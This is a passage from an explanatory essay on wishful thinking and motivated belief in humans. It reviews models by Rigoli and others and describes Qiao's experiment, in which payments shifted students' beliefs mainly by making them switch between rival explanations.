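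The effect of a larger prize on optimism helps distinguish between two drawbacks of a false belief. If the only drawback is a worse decision, a larger prize should not increase optimism, because the loss from that decision grows along with the pleasure of the belief. If the drawback is mainly the mental strain of believing something against the evidence, a larger prize should increase optimism, because the pleasure grows while the strain stays the same. Coutts concludes that the higher estimates are consistent with mental strain, but that theories of this kind still fail overall to explain how people's beliefs respond to money.

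Other experiments are more favourable to the theory. Zimmermann found that incentives for accurate beliefs weakened the bias. Engelmann and colleagues (2024) showed people patterns, some of which meant that they might get an electric shock or lose money. People were worse at recognising these patterns than the others. Higher payments for accuracy reduced this bias only when people could make the pattern clearer by trying harder. Payment may therefore work mainly by making people look or think more carefully, in which case it can't remove a bias that further thought wouldn't reveal.

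Researchers can also change how long people have to enjoy a belief. In a study by Drobner (2022), summarised by Qiao, people gave more weight to good news than to bad when they did not expect to learn the truth immediately, but treated both alike when they did. This fits the idea that people value a belief for the pleasure it gives while it lasts. People who are about to learn the truth may also be more careful because they don't want to be disappointed. In either case, voters may be freer to believe what they like than students awaiting a test result, because nobody will ever tell them for certain whether the death penalty deters murder.

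### Beliefs as unconscious decisions

Rigoli offers a different model, in which people form beliefs in two unconscious stages and are conscious only of the final belief. They first use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each answer is. They then consider how good or bad it would be to accept each answer if it were true and if it were false, and adopt the one with the highest expected value.

One of Rigoli's examples is Sally, who has just watched an interview with a climatologist. Suppose the first stage leaves her with a 40% probability that the climate is changing dramatically, and that accepting a correct answer is worth 5 and accepting a wrong one is worth 2. Accepting climate change then has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2, and rejecting it has an expected value of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8, so she rejects it. But if the thought of ignoring a real danger terrifies her, wrongly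 rejecting climate change might be worth −2 instead of 2. The expected value of rejecting it then falls to 2.2, so she accepts it. Two people could therefore assess the same interview identically in the first stage and reach opposite conclusions in the second.

This model doesn't predict that people will generally believe what they would like to be true. In Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, someone who fears cancer has a reason to think it unlikely, unless that belief would stop them from seeing a doctor in time. Rigoli expects people to overestimate the risk, because overlooking a real cancer is much worse than a false alarm. As evidence, Rigoli cites an experiment by Harris and colleagues (2009) about a child who picks apples in an orchard where some of the fruit is deadly. Participants gave a higher probability that the child would pick a poisonous apple if the father could respond to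 their estimate by building a fence. However, to make sure he built it, they may have given a higher number than they believed.

Barron's results fit Rigoli's prediction, as does Thaler's finding that people don't favour merely pleasant news, but Mayraz's results don't. Mayraz's participants, who looked at price charts, would receive their award whatever they believed, and the accuracy bonus gave them no reason to fear one kind of error more than the other. In Rigoli's model, such an award adds the same amount to the value of both answers, so it should leave beliefs unchanged. Qiao's experiment poses the same problem, because a larger payment for one outcome made people slightly more confident of it.

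Rigoli also uses the model to explain backfire effects. Tom, who is mildly sceptical about climate change, hears a warning about it from Jane, whom he hates. He becomes more sceptical because he can't bear to agree with her. Rigoli argues that models without motives can't explain this kind of change, but Cook and Lewandowsky's network produces it from beliefs about scientists alone. Rigoli's model is also very flexible, since a suitable choice of values can explain almost any belief. Researchers would have to measure what Tom or Sally stands to gain from each belief before they could test the model.

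### Believing something at will

Many philosophers object to any theory in which people choose their beliefs. If somebody offered you a large reward for believing it was raining when you could see it wasn't, you could say you believed it, but you couldn't make yourself believe it. The simple trade-off model gets this wrong, because a large enough *v* would make someone who is nearly certain a claim is false completely confident that it is true.

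Little's model penalizes departures from the evidence differently, which gives more believable results. A motive factor of 1.5 raises a belief from 50% to 60%, as in Maya's case under the simple model, but it raises a belief of 1% only to about 1.5%. In the simple model, the same wish would raise that belief to 11%.

Rigoli considers someone who has been promised a billion dollars for believing that Putin is president of the United States. His model assumes that a reward has a limited effect, however large it is, so it does not predict that this person will believe the claim. With the values used for Sally, a person who is sure a claim is false gets 5 for rejecting it and 2 for accepting it, so she would accept it only for an extra reward worth more than 3. If she thinks the claim has a 40% chance of being true, an extra reward worth more than 0.6 is enough. If the limit on a reward's effect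 lies between these two values, wishes can change what people believe when they are unsure, but not when they are certain a claim is false.

These theories also don't require people to consciously choose what they believe. People can decide to skip a medical test, stop reading a report, or look for flaws in one study and not another, and their beliefs will follow from what they find. Each of these choices can serve a wish that the person would deny having.

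## When two explanations fit the same data

Kunda argued that people can believe what they like only when they have a plausible case for it. If so, wishes should matter most when the same evidence supports two explanations that lead to opposite answers. Qiao set up this situation in a laboratory, then paid people in a way that made one of the answers more attractive.

### Carts, urns and payments

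In March 2025, 193 students at Purdue University saw pictures of two carts. Each cart held an urn marked X and an urn marked Y, and each urn held 20 purple and orange balls. A computer rolled a die to choose between X and Y, tossed a coin to choose the cart, and drew a ball from the chosen urn. The students saw only the ball's colour and reported how likely it was that the ball came from an X urn.

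The two carts are rival explanations of the ball, because a colour that suggests X in one cart usually suggests Y in the other. These are the numbers from one problem in which X and Y were equally likely:

| | Purple balls in urn X | Purple balls in urn Y | Belief in X after a purple ball | Belief in X after an orange ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the ball came from cart A | 14 | 5 | 74% | 29% |
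| If the ball came from cart B | 7 | 17 | 29% | 81% |

Students saw nine problems three times each in one block of rounds, and the same problems again in another block. In one block they received 5 tokens whichever urn the computer had chosen. In the other they received 25 tokens for an X urn and 5 for a Y urn, which gave them a reason to hope for X but no reason to think it more likely. In both blocks, accurate answers improved their chance of winning another 80 tokens. Qiao told everyone the odds on the die and the coin, so students could not start from different priors.

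### Averaging and choosing the best fit

Someone who follows Bayes' rule averages the answers from both explanations, giving more weight to the explanation that made the observed ball more probable. Under the best-fit rule, a person instead uses only the explanation that made the ball more probable and applies Bayes' rule within it.

The difference is easier to see with simpler numbers than Qiao's. Suppose the observed ball has a probability of 0.7 under X and 0.3 under Y if explanation A is true, and 0.3 under X and 0.6 under Y if explanation B is true. X and Y are equally likely beforehand, and so are A and B. The averager's belief in X is then (0.7 + 0.3) / (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.6), or 53%. The best-fit reasoner adopts A, because the ball had a 50% chance of appearing under A and only a 45% chance under B, and therefore believes in X at 70%.

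Now suppose that both people would prefer the answer to be Y, and that this wish leads them to give Y a weight of 0.6 and X a weight of 0.4. This is a motive factor of 1.5 in favour of Y. In Qiao's model, the weights multiply the probabilities within each explanation, so they also change how well each explanation seems to fit:

A: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46

B: 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.48

The averager's belief falls to 0.40/0.94, or 43%. The best-fit reasoner switches to B, and their belief falls to 0.12/0.48, or 25%. If they had stayed with A, the same wish would have lowered their belief only to 61%, so most of the fall comes from the switch.

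| Motive factor in favour of Y | Averager's belief in X | Explanation that seems to fit best | Best-fit reasoner's belief in X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no motive) | 53% | A | 70% |
| 1.3 | 46% | A | 64% |
| 1.4 | 44% | B | 26% |
| 1.5 | 43% | B | 25% |

A slightly stronger wish always moves the averager slightly further. It moves the best-fit reasoner by a similarly small amount until the motive factor passes 4/3, when B overtakes A and belief in X drops by more than half. After seeing the same ball, two best-fit reasoners with equally strong but opposite wishes would end at 78% and 25%, while two such averagers would end at 63% and 43%.

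As in Little's examples, someone with no motive who started out 60% confident in Y would give the same answers as the people who wanted Y. Qiao avoids this problem by fixing the prior with a die and changing only the payment.

### What the payments did

Qiao sorted the students by their answers in the equal-payment block. A statistical model that allowed for mistakes classified 132 of them (68%) as averagers and 33 (17%) as best-fit reasoners. The other 28 mostly repeated the odds on the die, whatever the ball's colour.

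Unequal payment raised belief in X by 1.7 percentage points overall. The increase was 8.4 points among best-fit reasoners and 0.5 points among averagers, though the 0.5-point increase could easily be due to chance. The number of students classified as best-fit reasoners depends on the statistical model. When Qiao allowed the groups to differ in how error-prone they were, a third of the students counted as best-fit reasoners. The effect on them was then 4.9 points, still clearly larger than the effect on averagers.

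Some students' answers look as if they switched explanations. In the cart problem above, a best-fit reasoner with no motive adopts cart B after a purple ball and cart A after an orange one, and so gives X a probability of 29% either way. Seven students gave almost exactly this answer when the payments were equal. When the payments were unequal, six of the seven gave answers close to 74% and 81%, the probabilities implied by the other cart in each case.

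A mirror-image problem gives a more systematic comparison. It swapped the labels so that the better-fitting cart already favoured X, and a student who hoped for X had no reason to switch. Among best-fit reasoners, unequal payment raised belief in X by 13.2 points in the original problem and by 2.7 points in the mirror image. The model predicts this difference, but with so few people it could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

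The payments should also have had more effect when the two explanations fitted almost equally well, because a weaker wish could then reverse their order. The estimated effect was larger in those cases, but the difference was not statistically significant. Qiao notes that 33 people and seven suitable problems were too few for a sensitive test. Students with very strong or very weak wishes would also have behaved the same way in every problem.

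An averager near 50% who moves by half a point has a motive factor of only about 1.02. Under Qiao's formula, a switch required a factor of at least 1.5 in every problem, and nearly 4 in one of them. Even Thaler's estimate for political news, about 1.25, would not have been enough. If best-fit reasoners had wished for X only as strongly as the averagers seem to have, hardly any of them would have switched. So they probably differed from the averagers in how much the payment swayed them, as well as in how they used the explanations.

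### How many people settle on one explanation

*Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2026) found best-fit reasoning to be much more common. In its main experiment, 300 Americans recruited online judged which of two bags a ball had come from. Two "robots" each proposed a way of filling the bags, and the computer used one of the proposals, chosen at random. After the draw, each robot gave the correct probability according to its own proposal, so participants only had to decide how to combine the two figures.

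A third of the answers matched the better-fitting robot's figure, and 12% matched the worse-fitting one's. Another 18% averaged the two figures, which overlooks the evidence the ball provides about which robot filled the bags. Only 8% matched Bayes' rule. When Aina and Schneider added a third robot whose figure was the correct Bayesian answer, using the best-fitting robot's figure was still the most common approach.

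Displaying the figures may explain part of the gap between the two studies, since people can easily copy a figure they are shown. When Qiao displayed similar figures to 85 new students, 17% of answers were within five points of the best-fit prediction, compared with 12% in the main experiment. But 36% were still close to the Bayesian average.

Qiao's count of averagers may also overstate how many students used Bayes' rule. In the problem above, the correct average after a purple ball is 49%, while splitting the difference between the carts gives 51% and ignoring the ball gives 50%. Other problems separate these approaches better, but many of the students classified as averagers may still have used a shortcut. It is safer to conclude that most of them did not rely on a single cart.

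Best-fit reasoning breaks Bayes' rule even when nobody wants a particular answer. One of Aina and Schneider's pairs of robots shows how:

| | Purple balls in bag A | Purple balls in bag B | Belief in bag A after purple | Belief in bag A after orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First robot | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 25% | 63% |
| Second robot | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 83% | 17% |
| Bayes' rule | | | 60% | 43% |

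The second robot fits a purple ball better, and the first fits an orange ball better. A best-fit reasoner goes from 50% to 83% after purple and to 63% after orange, becoming more confident of bag A whichever colour is drawn, which is the same mistake the roulette gambler makes. Aina and Schneider could compare the same person's answers to both colours in 300 cases. Bayes' rule requires the two answers to move in opposite directions, but in about half of these cases they did not. These participants had no stake in either bag, although people who grow more confident after any evidence can look as if they are protecting a cherished belief.

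### Patterns that are hard to see

Evidence that is hard to make out can also leave room for wishful thinking. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* by making some patterns harder to recognise than others. In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam briefly saw a striped patch and judged whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock, and in others a right tilt did. Their answers had no effect on the shock. Three later experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money and used other patterns as well.

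Across the four experiments, people correctly identified 78% of the harmless patterns and 70% of the threatening ones. The gap was larger for harder patterns in every experiment. In the first, it was about 8 points for the hardest tilts and 2 to 3 points for the others. Raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 made people more anxious but had no clear effect on the bias. The bias therefore seems to have depended more on how clear the evidence was than on how much people stood to lose.

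A motive factor that stays constant however clear the evidence is would still produce some of this pattern, because it changes a belief near 50% much more than one near certainty. Under the best-fit rule, clear evidence can also make one explanation fit so much better than the other that a modest wish can't change which one ranks first.

In a fifth experiment, Engelmann and colleagues gave 600 people the same prospects but described them as either possible losses or possible gains. People who faced losses were 14 points worse at recognising the unwelcome pattern, while those who faced gains were about 5 points better. Qiao's students could only gain, so a threatened loss might have changed their beliefs more. As in Barron's experiment, people who stood to gain may also have understated their hopes, which could have hidden part of the effect in both studies.

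### From a small wish to a large disagreement

The vaccine report from the beginning can illustrate how a motive and ordinary inference might combine outside the laboratory. Suppose a newcomer, Nina, thinks the vaccine is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the researchers are equally likely to be honest or dishonest. She accepts the same probabilities as Ruth and Daniel for what each kind of researcher would report. The chance of a reassuring report is then 50% if the researchers are honest and 60% if they are not. If Nina is a best-fit reasoner with no preference, she decides the researchers are dishonest, and her belief that the vaccine is safe falls from 50% to 33%.

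If Nina hopes that the vaccine is safe, with a motive factor of 1.5, honesty becomes the better-fitting explanation and her belief rises to 93%. Most of that confidence comes from ordinary inference, since anyone who started at 50% and was sure the researchers were honest would reach 90%. Her hope raised her belief mainly by leading her to trust the researchers, so a psychologist who asked her about them afterwards, and used her answer to calculate a Bayesian benchmark, would find her almost unbiased. An averager with the same hope would reach 68%, compared with 59% without it.

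Motivated and Bayesian explanations can therefore both be partly right about the same person. But best-fit reasoning isn't fully Bayesian, because it ignores how plausible each explanation was beforehand. That did the students no harm in the experiment, since Qiao's coin made the two carts equally likely, but it is riskier in ordinary life. A person who judges explanations only by fit could accept an elaborate conspiracy theory because it predicts the evidence perfectly. Qiao also points out that interested parties often choose which explanations to present, and could offer one that fits both the data and their audience's wishes.

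It is uncertain how much of this applies to politics. Qiao's payments were real, unlike the hypothetical tax in the study by Gelpí and colleagues, but an X urn was worth only about 13 cents more than a Y urn. The students had no pride or friendships at stake, so they had little belief utility to gain beyond a few seconds of hope. They also had two explanations with exact probabilities, whereas voters must usually find explanations themselves or take them from someone else. In a survey after the experiment, best-fit reasoners expressed somewhat more extreme views on economic disputes, which Qiao considers only weak evidence of a wider connection.

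The experiment also recorded only beliefs, so the switches between explanations are inferred from the size of the jumps. Qiao proposes asking people which explanation they rely on as well as what they believe, and testing whether encouraging them to weigh several explanations makes their wishes influence their beliefs less.
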